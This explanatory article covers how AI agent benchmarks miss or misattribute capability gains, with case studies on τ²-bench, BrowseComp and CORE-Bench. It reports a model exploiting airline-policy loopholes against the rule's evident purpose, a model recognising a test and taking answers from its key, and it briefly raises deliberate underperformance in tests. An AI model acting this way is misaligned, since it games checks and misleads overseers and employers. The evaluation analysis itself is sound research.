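# Can evaluations detect capability gains they were not designed to observe?

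## How a test can miss an improvement

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running code, or playing and negotiating with other agents. Nearly all agents are now built around a large language model. Developers, governments and customers find out what an agent can do mostly by testing it. A benchmark is a standard test, usually consisting of dozens or hundreds of tasks and a procedure for marking the results. It produces a score, such as 62 percent of tasks solved, which people use to decide whether an agent is ready for release, whether it needs stronger safeguards, and whether a new version is better than the old one.

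Comparing versions of an agent by score only works if the score changes when the agent improves. An agent can get better at reasoning, planning or coordinating with a partner without its score changing, depending on how the test is designed.

### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation starts from a protocol, which sets the tasks, the tools the agent may use, its limits on time or text, the number of attempts, the feedback it gets along the way and, in tests of cooperation, its partners. The test then keeps a record of some of what the agent does under these conditions, which may be a full transcript or only the final answer. A scoring rule turns the record into a number. The rule can be a script that compares answers with a key, a set of software tests, a human marker or another language model acting as judge. Finally, someone uses the number to make a claim about the agent, such as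 "this agent is good at repairing software".

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as the output of a pipeline rather than a direct observation of capability. Capability here means what an agent can do under stated conditions, whether or not a particular test brings it out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls the work of bringing it out capability elicitation. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that evaluators can seriously misjudge a model without this work. Elicitation includes finding suitable prompts and building a good scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent.

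With these parts in hand, an undetected gain has a simple definition. Two agents differ in capability, and yet their expected scores, the averages over many runs of the same test, are equal:

$$E[S \mid \text{old agent}] = E[S \mid \text{new agent}]$$

### Five ways for a gain to vanish

Suppose a firm tests bookkeeping agents on 20 tasks. Each task is a workbook of linked spreadsheets that contains a wrong entry. The agent has up to 30 steps to find the entry, fix it and write the correct year-end total in a named cell. The test keeps only this total, which a script compares with an answer key. The old agent passes 12 tasks. The new agent is better at tracing an error from one sheet to the next, which is the skill the firm cares about. The test could miss this improvement in at least five ways.

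The protocol may hide the gain. On six of the eight tasks that the old agent failed, the wrong entry is many sheets away from the total. The new agent could trace it in 50 steps, but the test stops it at 30, so both agents score 12. The agents would also tie if no task required tracing, or if all 20 were so easy that both agents passed every one. Evaluators call that last kind of test saturated, because the best agents score too high for it to distinguish them. A broken test environment can also hide a gain. Dong and colleagues found a task that asked for a computer's battery level on a virtual machine with no battery data, so no agent could have completed it.

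If the step limit is generous instead, the new agent might trace the wrong entry on those six tasks but then add up the total incorrectly, while the old agent never finds the entry. The agents behave very differently, but the test records only one cell per task, and both agents put a wrong number in it. Many published benchmarks keep or release very little data, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that missing results for individual tasks worsen existing doubts about benchmarks.

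If the firm had stored the whole transcript, anyone could see the difference. But the script checks only the cell, so the scores are again 12 and 12. If the scoring rule gave half a point for finding the right entry, they would be 12 and 15. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which some agents wrote their own software tests and made more intermediate progress, but none of that progress counted towards the final score.

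Worse, the rule can count the gain as failure. Suppose whoever wrote the answer key missed a second error in three of the workbooks. The old agent missed it too, so its totals matched the key and it passed. The new agent catches the second error and fails all three. It also solves three tasks that the old agent could not, so its score stays at 12 (12 − 3 + 3). If it had improved only in thoroughness, its score would have fallen to 9.

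This fault is common in real tests. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop agents had marked as failures, using two language models as judges and two groups of human reviewers. They judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3 percent) wrong. In 16 of those runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work, and in the other 7 the task itself was broken. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 10.4 to 22.0 percent. They looked only at failures, so they could not estimate how many passes were undeserved.

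Software benchmarks can also mark correct work as wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 software-repair problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts each. Engineers found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the hidden tests call a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working repair fails unless the agent guesses the name. The audit covered only problems that a strong model found hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower, but further improvement would have to show on those hard problems. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark for building data pipelines, repairing the grading script and removing unreliable parts of the answer key let the same agent pass 20 more of 203 items. One of those items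 needed both repairs because either fault alone was enough to fail correct work.

In the last of the five cases, the score rises but people credit the wrong ability. The new bookkeeping agent passes 16 tasks, and the firm announces that it traces errors better. The score rose because four of the workbooks were in an old file format that the previous agent could not open. The firm misses the improvement in reading files, and the test provides no evidence that tracing improved. This case falls outside the equation above because the expected scores differ, but the firm still doesn't know what has changed. OpenAI's audit found a similar problem. Every leading model that the company probed could reproduce, for at least some problems, the original human repair or exact details of the problem text, which means the models had been trained on this material. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly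 reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them.

Luck can also hide an improvement. An agent with an independent 60 percent chance of passing each of 20 tasks will average 12 passes, but in about 96 runs out of 100 the count will fall anywhere between 8 and 16. Raising the chance to 70 percent adds only two passes on average, so the improvement can easily go unnoticed in a single comparison. Using more tasks and more runs solves this problem, but not the other five.

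### What rescoring can recover

A firm that suspects it has missed something will want to go back over its old results. Information theory puts a limit on how much this can achieve. Write C for the agent's capability, B for its behaviour in the test, R for the record and S for the score, and hold the protocol fixed. Each of these depends on the agent only through the one before it, so they form a chain, C → B → R → S. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, usually counted in bits. The data-processing inequality states that no step of processing can increase it:

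$$I(C;S) \le I(C;R) \le I(C;B)$$

A score cannot contain more information about an agent's capability than the record it is based on, and the record cannot contain more than the agent's behaviour. This is true of any scoring rule, even if the scorer is a human expert or a language model far more able than the agent under test.

The bookkeeping test illustrates how much information a score can lose. A count of passes from 0 to 20 has 21 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. A list of which tasks passed can carry up to 20 bits, and a transcript of several thousand words can carry far more. Once every agent passes all 20 tasks, the count is always 20 and carries no information.

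The inequality assumes that the marker knows the agent only through the record. If the marker also knows which company built the agent, and lets the company's reputation influence the marks, the score will carry information from outside the chain. General knowledge about other agents does not violate the assumption, because it can help the marker interpret the record but adds no facts about this agent's run.

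Rescoring can recover only what the test recorded. If the scoring rule ignored a gain or counted it as failure, evaluators may find it by applying a better rule to the old records. If the records omitted the gain, evaluators have to rerun the test and record more. If the protocol suppressed the gain, even a complete record of the old run won't show it, and evaluators have to rerun the test under different conditions.

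Dong and colleagues show that model judges can find less wrongly rejected work when the record leaves out information. When the screenshots were removed from transcripts of the same agent runs, one judge's count fell from 14 cases to 8 and the other's from 10 to 6.

The most direct evidence that transcripts can reveal an improvement that scores miss comes from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which used past models to imitate saturation. The researchers took tasks that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved, and collected transcripts in which models from the following half-year also solved them. Scores on these tasks can't distinguish the models, since all of them succeeded. The researchers then tried to predict from the transcripts alone how the newer models would do on harder tasks. They measured ability on those tasks with item response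 theory, a statistical method that estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each item together.

Pairwise judging worked best. In this method, a language model compares two correct solutions and estimates which came from the more capable solver. Across 16 models and four subject areas, the method's mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigned each new model the average ability of the older ones. In cybersecurity tasks, deleting the agents' exchanges with their tools from the record raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79, but in coding the same deletion made no difference.

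The inequality means that information may survive, not that anybody can read it. In the same study, judges calibrated on the previous generation of models badly underestimated reasoning models in mathematics. These models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, first appear in the sample among the releases of early 2025. The squared error was 6.20 for them, against 0.24 for ordinary models of the same period. Removing the extra reasoning text roughly halved the error, but it was still many times larger than for ordinary models. The calibration was based on how improvement looked among older models, and this improvement looked different. The method did worst on the most novel change in the sample, which is a problem if it is meant to detect unforeseen gains.

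### Whether the test measures the ability in question

The bookkeeping firm's mistake over file formats is a problem of construct validity, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct its makers say it measures.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how well the makers of language-model benchmarks attend to this. It describes how benchmark makers choose a phenomenon, turn it into a task, score the task with a metric and then make a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading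 conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read the remaining 445.

Of these benchmarks, 78.2 percent defined the phenomenon they were testing, but the reviewers found 47.8 percent of the definitions contested. Convenience sampling, which means choosing tasks because they are readily available, occurred in 27.0 percent. Exact matching was part of the scoring in 81.3 percent and the only scoring method in 40.7 percent. It gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of the others a reader could not tell a small real improvement from noise. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to was offered in 53.4 percent.

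For most articles, a single expert made the primary judgement behind these figures. Two experts reviewed 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and it stops at 2024, before many current agent tests appeared. Still, the reviewers' individual judgement is unlikely to explain the low figure for statistics and the high one for exact matching.

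Automated grading may be part of the reason a test misses an improvement. The International Network notes that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they come under pressure to test whatever is easy to grade automatically, and can end up measuring a convenient proxy instead of the ability they cared about.

Researchers disagree about what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl define a construct by its relations to other abilities and to observable results, and they consider a test valid if its scores correlate with other measurements as those relations predict. For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Denny Borsboom requires that the ability exist and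 that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Borsboom's account fits undetected gains most closely, since the ability has changed and the score has not. But it requires evaluators to show that a language model has something like reasoning as an internal attribute, which Freiesleben thinks they cannot yet do. He recommends Cronbach and Meehl's account.

Even without settling this, evaluators can use the related practical warning about construct underrepresentation, which occurs when a test omits part of the ability it is meant to measure. Reasoning includes continuing a sequence, working through a syllogism and planning a search over many steps. A "reasoning benchmark" made up entirely of number sequences would miss an improvement in planning as surely as a test with a step limit would.

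### What a pass proves, and what a failure proves

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on an AI system's capabilities but not upper bounds. They say that completing a task conclusively shows that the system has the capability. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the system might have succeeded with further training, a better scaffold or a different style of interaction, and evaluators have no principled method for telling whether they have elicited its best performance.

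On a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, one type of flaw. Another team then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when allowed several. The original result therefore understated the success rate the model could reach with repeated attempts by a factor of twenty.

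The part of the argument about failures holds up well, but it can be overstated. Repeated failures support an upper bound on how often an agent succeeds under the test's conditions, but not under other conditions. Barnett and Thiergart accept that if evaluators could reliably draw out more of a model's abilities than attackers could, the evaluators' failure to find a dangerous use would be informative about human misuse. They see no such comparison for an agent acting on its own, which might use abilities its evaluators never discovered or deliberately underperform during tests.

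A pass is weaker evidence of a capability than "conclusively" suggests. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success under the test protocol requires that capability. In one of their cases, a task asked for an efficient sorting procedure. The agent submitted the best known solution, which was public, and received full marks with no sign of having searched for one itself. Undemanding tests also weaken the evidence from a pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, found tasks whose tests check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

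A pass therefore proves that, under the test conditions, the agent could produce something the scoring rule accepts. That is a lower bound on a narrower ability than "can devise algorithms" or "can repair software", and inferring those broader abilities takes further argument. Chance also affects pass rates. An agent with a true pass rate of 40 percent will pass 12 or more of 20 tasks about 6 percent of the time. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody knows how well a capability shown in one setting will carry over to another.

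If the old bookkeeping agent and the new one both pass 12 tasks, this shows at best that each can do at least that much. The new one could still be far better, or somewhat worse. A rise from 12 to 16 does not establish that the new agent is better either, if the firm spent a month tuning prompts and tools for it and an afternoon on the old one. To compare the agents, evaluators have to bring both close to their best performance. Giving both the same prompt does not ensure this. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, evaluators learn little about what a model could do with a good prompt by testing it with one that suits it badly.

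## τ²-bench: an airline test that marked unexpected solutions as failures

A test can mark good work as a failure, even when its answer key contains no slips, if the agent finds a solution the key's writer didn't expect. This happened in τ²-bench, a test made by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, to evaluate such agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes three sections, set in an online shop, an airline and a phone company. The airline section has 50 tasks and comes from an older test called τ-bench.

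### How the test works

In each airline task, the agent plays a booking clerk. It receives a written policy and twelve tools, six for looking up information and six for changing a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions about what the customer wants, knows and will accept. In one task, the customer wants to book a flight for two people but will drop the second passenger if the price is above $500.

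Most of the conversation doesn't affect the grade. Each task comes with a gold solution, which is a set of actions that would resolve the request. The benchmark uses it to determine what the database should look like at the end. There is no partial credit. As *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains, an airline run passes only if the database is in the right state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

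*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the database comparison rigorous and deterministic, but the target of a deterministic comparison can still be wrong. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes the gold solution as one valid way to resolve a request, so there may be others. An agent still passes if it reaches the same final database by a different path, but it fails if it changes a booking the gold solution left alone, even when it has good reasons for the change.

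The simulated customers also make mistakes. Annotators who reviewed 100 airline conversations for Barres and colleagues found 13 in which the simulated customer's error made the task impossible to complete.

### Two ways around a ban

The airline's cheapest ticket is basic economy, and the policy states that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." In some tasks, a customer with this ticket asks to change flights, and the answer key lists refusal as the correct response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which the company released that November, reports that the model found two ways to help these customers anyway.

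One unexpected solution was to cancel the reservation and book a new one. The policy allows an agent to cancel a reservation if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, if the airline has cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if the customer's insurance covers the reason. It doesn't forbid the customer from then buying another ticket. Suppose a customer bought a basic economy ticket this morning for a Tuesday flight and now needs to fly on Wednesday. The agent may not move the booking, but it may cancel it, refund the money and sell the customer a ticket for Wednesday. Opus 4.5 reasoned that cancelling and rebooking did not count as modifying the reservation.

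The other was to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight:

1. The policy lets any customer who hasn't flown yet change cabin, including customers in basic economy. The agent moves the reservation up to economy, and the customer pays the difference in price.
2. The reservation is no longer basic economy, so the ban no longer covers it. The agent changes the flight, keeping the same origin and destination.
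3. If the customer wishes, the agent moves the reservation back down to basic economy. The policy then entitles the customer to a refund of any difference in price.

The policy permits each step by itself and doesn't mention combining them. The booking software doesn't stop the agent either. The policy states that the software doesn't check whether flight changes follow the rules, so the agent has to check.

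Anthropic quotes the model's reasoning text. In one run, the model proposed upgrading the cabin and then modifying the flight, and concluded that this would be within policy. In another, it wrote "This is heartbreaking" about a customer who had to reschedule after a death in the family. Nobody had instructed the model to look for such solutions, and several versions of it showed this behaviour during training.

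The test compares the final database with an answer key in which the customer still has the original flight, as they would after a refusal. Both routes failed because they changed the flight. An agent that refused would pass whether it never noticed the upgrade route or noticed it and decided that the airline wouldn't want it used. The database is the same in both cases, so only the transcript can show whether the agent noticed the route.

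### What happened to the scores

Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline section and ran three of its models on both versions. The table lists the models' scores in order of release, with the other two sections for comparison.

| Section | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (original) | 63% | 70% | 70.1% |
| Airline (corrected) | 77.9% | 77.4% | 87.8% |
| Retail | 86.8% | 86.2% | 88.9% |
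| Telecom | 71.5% | 98% | 98.2% |

Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 0.1 points on the original version and by 10.4 points on the corrected one. An airline choosing between them based on the original scores would have had no reason to prefer Opus 4.5, the newer model.

The correction had the opposite effect on the comparison between the two older models. Sonnet 4.5 had seemed 7 points better than Opus 4.1, but after the correction it was half a point worse. Its telecom score was 26.5 points higher, so it had improved at something, but the airline scores no longer showed any improvement. The change was visible only because Anthropic rescored the older models along with the new one.

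Anthropic gives no margins of error for these scores. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, so the 10.4-point lead equals about five tasks and the 0.5-point deficit equals a quarter of one, which is too small to mean anything. A footnote in the same document lists Opus 4.5's score on the original version as 67.9 percent instead of 70.1, without explaining the difference. The lower score would put the model 2.1 points behind Sonnet 4.5. With either score, the original test showed no real improvement.

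### How much the loopholes explain

Anthropic says its corrections dealt with several faults in the tasks and the grading, and the loopholes were only one of them. Opus 4.1 gained 14.9 points from the corrections, nearly as much as the 17.7 that Opus 4.5 gained. Because Anthropic reports only totals, the table doesn't show which corrections helped which model. It therefore can't establish that Opus 4.5 reasoned better than its predecessors and lost points for it.

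An independent audit gives a rough estimate of how many tasks policy loopholes affected. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) searched the airline policy clause by clause for gaps, ambiguities and contradictions, then checked which of these had affected real runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. The audit found 15 loopholes and 7 affected tasks out of 50. Two of these tasks depend on cancelling and rebooking, and two on upgrading and then changing the flight.

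Those four tasks are worth at most 8 points, and all seven are worth at most 14. Even if Opus 4.5 had failed every run of the seven before the correction and passed every run afterwards, they would not fully explain a rise of 17.7 points. Opus 4.5 may have found ways around the rules in tasks where Cao's three models did not, so 14 points isn't a strict limit. Still, other repairs probably account for much of the rise.

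The audit does support the narrower claim that loopholes can hide a stronger model's lead. GPT-5 scored highest of the three models on the unaffected tasks, at 64.5 percent, but its score fell to 32.1 percent on the seven affected tasks. Kimi's score fell from 48.3 to 42.9 percent and Mistral's from 40.7 to 35.7. Leaving out the seven tasks widened GPT-5's lead over Kimi from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Cao found that GPT-5 tried workarounds most often, while Kimi was the most inclined to refuse. He argues that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's score should have dropped least.

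That argument is plausible, but it rests on few runs. Each model had 28 runs on the affected tasks. GPT-5 passed 9, Mistral 10 and Kimi 12, and chance could easily have produced that order. GPT-5's drop is less likely to be due to chance, because at its usual rate it would have passed about 18.

The inference has another gap because Anthropic doesn't explain how its corrected version handles the loopholes. That version could accept the workarounds as correct, or it could change the tasks to rule them out. In the second case, the 87.8 percent score would reflect how well Opus 4.5 serves customers when the rules are clear, and the reasoning that found the loopholes would still earn no credit.

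Anthropic, which made the correction, also had an interest in the result. It knew which tasks its own model had failed, and looking for faults in those tasks will seldom reveal undeserved passes. The table includes no competitor's model on the corrected version, so readers can't tell whether the repairs helped Anthropic's models more than others.

Outsiders have confirmed that the airline tasks had many faults, but not that all of Anthropic's corrections were right. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. Some tasks ask for actions on dates that have already passed. Barres and colleagues revised the tasks for τ²-bench, so the count may not apply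 to the newer test.

Princeton also publishes results for the 26 tasks without known faults. The highest accuracy on its leaderboard is 58.8 percent on the full set and 83.1 percent on these 26. The gap between the best and worst of the 13 listed agents grows from 37.5 to 51 points, so the faulty tasks had made the agents look more alike than they were. Kirgis and colleagues analysed transcripts from the same older test and concluded that, because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, it had understated by nearly 50 percent how often leading agents pass a task on all five attempts.

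Sierra has since accepted many of the complaints. *𝜏³-Bench*, its announcement of the next version, credits an audit by Amazon and several corrections from Anthropic. By Cao's count, the new version changes 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that he had identified. It does not change the policy. Two tasks depend on the workaround of upgrading and then changing the flight, and in the new version the agent should use it in one and refuse it in the other. Sierra settled each case through the instructions to the simulated customer, so the policy still contains no general rule about the workaround.

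Cao thinks a single clarifying sentence in the policy would have helped more. He also found two ambiguities in the online shop's rules, but the shop's tools kept them from affecting any run by blocking further changes once an agent had modified an order.

### Better reasoning or a disregard for the rules

Anthropic offers two interpretations of what Opus 4.5 did. One is that the model displayed capability, since finding the upgrade route took close reading and planning over several steps. It had to combine rules from different parts of the policy and notice that one action would change which rule applied to the next.

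It is less clear whether this was a new capability. Anthropic doesn't report how often Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 tried the same thing. Some of the models in Cao's audit also attempted workarounds, so the ability was not unique to Opus 4.5. The models may differ partly in how readily they use a loophole once they find it.

A less flattering interpretation is that the model followed the policy's wording but defeated its purpose. An airline that bans changes to its cheapest tickets presumably doesn't want its clerks to make them through a workaround. A company using such an agent could lose money on every booking of this kind, so a higher score would be a poor guide to whether the agent should be deployed.

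The purpose of the ban is debatable, though. AFAR's *United Airlines Is Changing Its Cancellation Policy Again* reports that United lets basic economy customers pay to upgrade to a standard economy ticket, which they can then reschedule. United therefore sells the first two steps of the upgrade route. Moving the customer back down afterwards and refunding the difference is much harder to defend, because the customer then gets the higher fare's flexibility for free. An answer key that requires a refusal marks the route as a failure with or without that last step.

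Anthropic also tested a clearer policy, which said that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, not only direct changes. With this wording, the model stopped using the loopholes, though Anthropic gives no figures. If the result holds, Opus 4.5 was able to refuse all along, and its failures on these tasks came from how it read an ambiguous rule. This doesn't entirely excuse the behaviour, because companies' rules always have gaps, and an employer would want an agent to consider a rule's purpose before exploiting a gap in it.

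A single pass or fail can't measure both the agent's planning and its compliance with its employer's policy. If evaluators pass the workaround, they reward the agent for getting around the policy, and if they fail it, they count the agent's planning as an error. They could instead record separately whether the agent found the workaround and whether it used it, which would require grading the transcript as well as the database.

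Anthropic advised against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, left out the airline results because Sierra had not yet adopted the fixes.

### When unplanned behaviour raises a score

The opposite problem occurred when Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that test how well an agent can find obscure facts on the web. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model detected that it was being evaluated, identified the test and took correct answers from the answer key. The grading credited it with answering the questions.

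After publishing the scores, Anthropic ran an improved version of its software for detecting cheating, which flagged solutions that the earlier version had missed. In the runs where one agent worked alone, the software flagged three more cases. Anthropic marked all three as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In the runs where one agent directed several others, the software flagged eleven. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Anthropic calls all of these "unintended solutions" and doesn't say in its list of corrections how many involved recognising the test.

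The effect on the score was tiny compared with the airline case, but no one could ever have detected it from the final answers. Recognising a test and obtaining its answers also takes considerable skill, which was scored as web research.

When Anthropic reran the eleven questions, the model still answered eight correctly. If the company had marked all eleven as wrong, it would have replaced an overestimate of the model's research ability with an underestimate.

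## CORE-Bench: a scaffold and an answer key built for weaker agents

Faults in the airline test's tasks and answer key hid how well Claude Opus 4.5 did. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, also underrated the model, because its grading rejected some correct answers and its standard scaffold limited the model's performance. The first published score was 42 percent, and it rose to 95 percent within two weeks with no change to the model.

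### Reproducing a paper

A study is computationally reproducible if someone else can run its code on its data and get the same results. Studies often fail to meet this standard. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) examined 28 machine-learning papers from a reproducibility challenge, all published with code and data, and found that only 18 were completely reproducible.

CORE-Bench uses 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, all from CodeOcean, a website that hosts research code in a form other people can run. The team that built the benchmark checked that it could reproduce each paper's results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises the use of CodeOcean because it favours projects that are already reproducible.

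The hardest version uses 45 of the papers for testing. The agent receives the code, the data and a README file with instructions. It has to install the right software packages, work out which command to run, and find the results in the files the code produces. It must then answer questions about the results, such as how accurate a neural network was after ten rounds of training. It passes a task only if it answers every question about that paper correctly.

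In 2024, AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, passed 6.7 percent of the tasks running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Siegel and colleagues read logs of failed runs on a separate set of papers and modified the scaffold to prevent the most common mistakes. Their version, CORE-Agent, added hints to the prompt, such as to work out which packages the code needs before running it, and a script that checked the format of submitted answers. The changes took a few days and raised GPT-4o's score to 21.5 percent. They expected stronger models to need fewer such adjustments.

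### From 42 to 95 percent

CORE-Bench later became part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, on which Princeton researchers and their collaborators compare models across several benchmarks. In November 2025 they tested Opus 4.5 with a newer version of CORE-Agent and reported a score of 42 percent. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold for coding agents, and told the team that it scored far higher. The team confirmed his results in December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

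With Claude Code the model scored 78 percent, and after the team had corrected the grading by hand it scored 95 percent. In tasks, the three scores are 19 of 45, 35 of 45 and 42 of 44, because the team removed one task. The new scaffold therefore added 16 passes and the regrading added seven. (The team found grading faults in eight tasks, so the script had presumably passed the model on one of them already.)

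Opus 4.5 didn't need a larger budget to get the extra passes. The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists $87 for the Claude Code run and at least $153 for the runs that scored 42 percent, though these costs ignore discounts for text the model has already processed.

The effects of the scaffold and the answer key can't be separated completely. The team regraded the Claude Code run but gave no regraded score for CORE-Agent, which may also have lost marks for correct answers. The 16 extra passes measure the effect of the scaffold under a faulty answer key.

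Most of the grading faults came from a rule that was meant to be lenient. Some research code gives slightly different results each time, so the researchers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. For *n* runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation *s*, the interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

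where *t* comes from a standard statistical table and is 4.30 for three runs. The margin is then about five standard deviations. If three runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the script accepts anything from 0.77 to 0.87. If all three give 0.8214, the standard deviation is zero and so is the margin, and an agent that reports 0.82137 fails. Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. For numerical answers to the rest, the rule allowed no tolerance at all.

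Other tasks were underspecified, so an agent could interpret the question reasonably and still fail. The team removed one task that was impossible because its code had to download a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

### One scaffold for every model

Changing the scaffold did not help every model. These are the scores before any regrading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks passed |
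|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +16 |

Opus 4.5 passed four fewer tasks than Opus 4.1, the model it replaced, when both used CORE-Agent, but 16 more when both used Claude Code. Anyone who relied on CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold, would have concluded that Anthropic's newer model was slightly worse at these tasks.

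Each score comes from a single run, so a difference of four tasks out of 45 could easily be luck. Opus 4.1 may not work better with CORE-Agent. Luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 16 tasks.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier tests on its nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of its chosen models with the same scaffold. Published comparisons therefore mixed differences between models with differences between scaffolds. This was a good reason for the leaderboard to use the same scaffold throughout, which seems to solve the problem.

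It works if a scaffold adds roughly the same amount to every model's score. Write the expected score of model *i* in scaffold *j* as

$$E[S_{ij}] = m_i + s_j + d_{ij}$$

where *m* is the model's contribution, *s* the scaffold's, and *d* depends on how well the two fit together. If *d* is always zero, *s* cancels out when two models use the same scaffold, and any scaffold will give the same gap between them. If *d* is large, the gap depends on which scaffold the evaluators happened to choose. A scaffold that suits the old model and hampers the new one can then cancel a real improvement or reverse it.

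Kapoor and colleagues had already seen signs of this on a test of web navigation, where Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. The team later wrote that it had assumed models and scaffolds were loosely coupled, knowing that the assumption might one day fail.

The team isn't sure why CORE-Agent failed so badly for Opus 4.5. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. If so, part of the improvement depends on using the two together, and a customer who uses the model with different software may not get it. Another possible reason is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, hindered a stronger one.

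Similar effects appear on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, more than any other setup choice. An earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), compares its own result for a version of DeepSeek R1, 33 percent, with the 57.6 percent that the model's developer obtained using a different scaffold. Some models in the review's tests often failed because they couldn't operate the tools they were given.

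Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. It warns that adapting the scaffold to each model makes direct comparison difficult and encourages evaluators to keep adjusting until the score rises. That danger is real, but Opus 4.5 is a counterexample to the advice to compare models using a standard scaffold. Many evaluators still follow that advice. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model in one uniform scaffold to keep the comparison fair.

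A standard scaffold also has to change eventually. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits at the same time in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It re-evaluated key models and now leaves the older results out of its default graph.

A lower score can even hide new successes. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models with and without scaffolds. On 198 difficult science questions, each of three scaffolds lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score. With each scaffold, the model missed 18 to 36 questions that it had answered correctly alone, but it also correctly answered 8 to 13 that it had missed alone. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model that answers the same questions twice will rarely miss exactly the same ones.

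### Why the grading faults surfaced late

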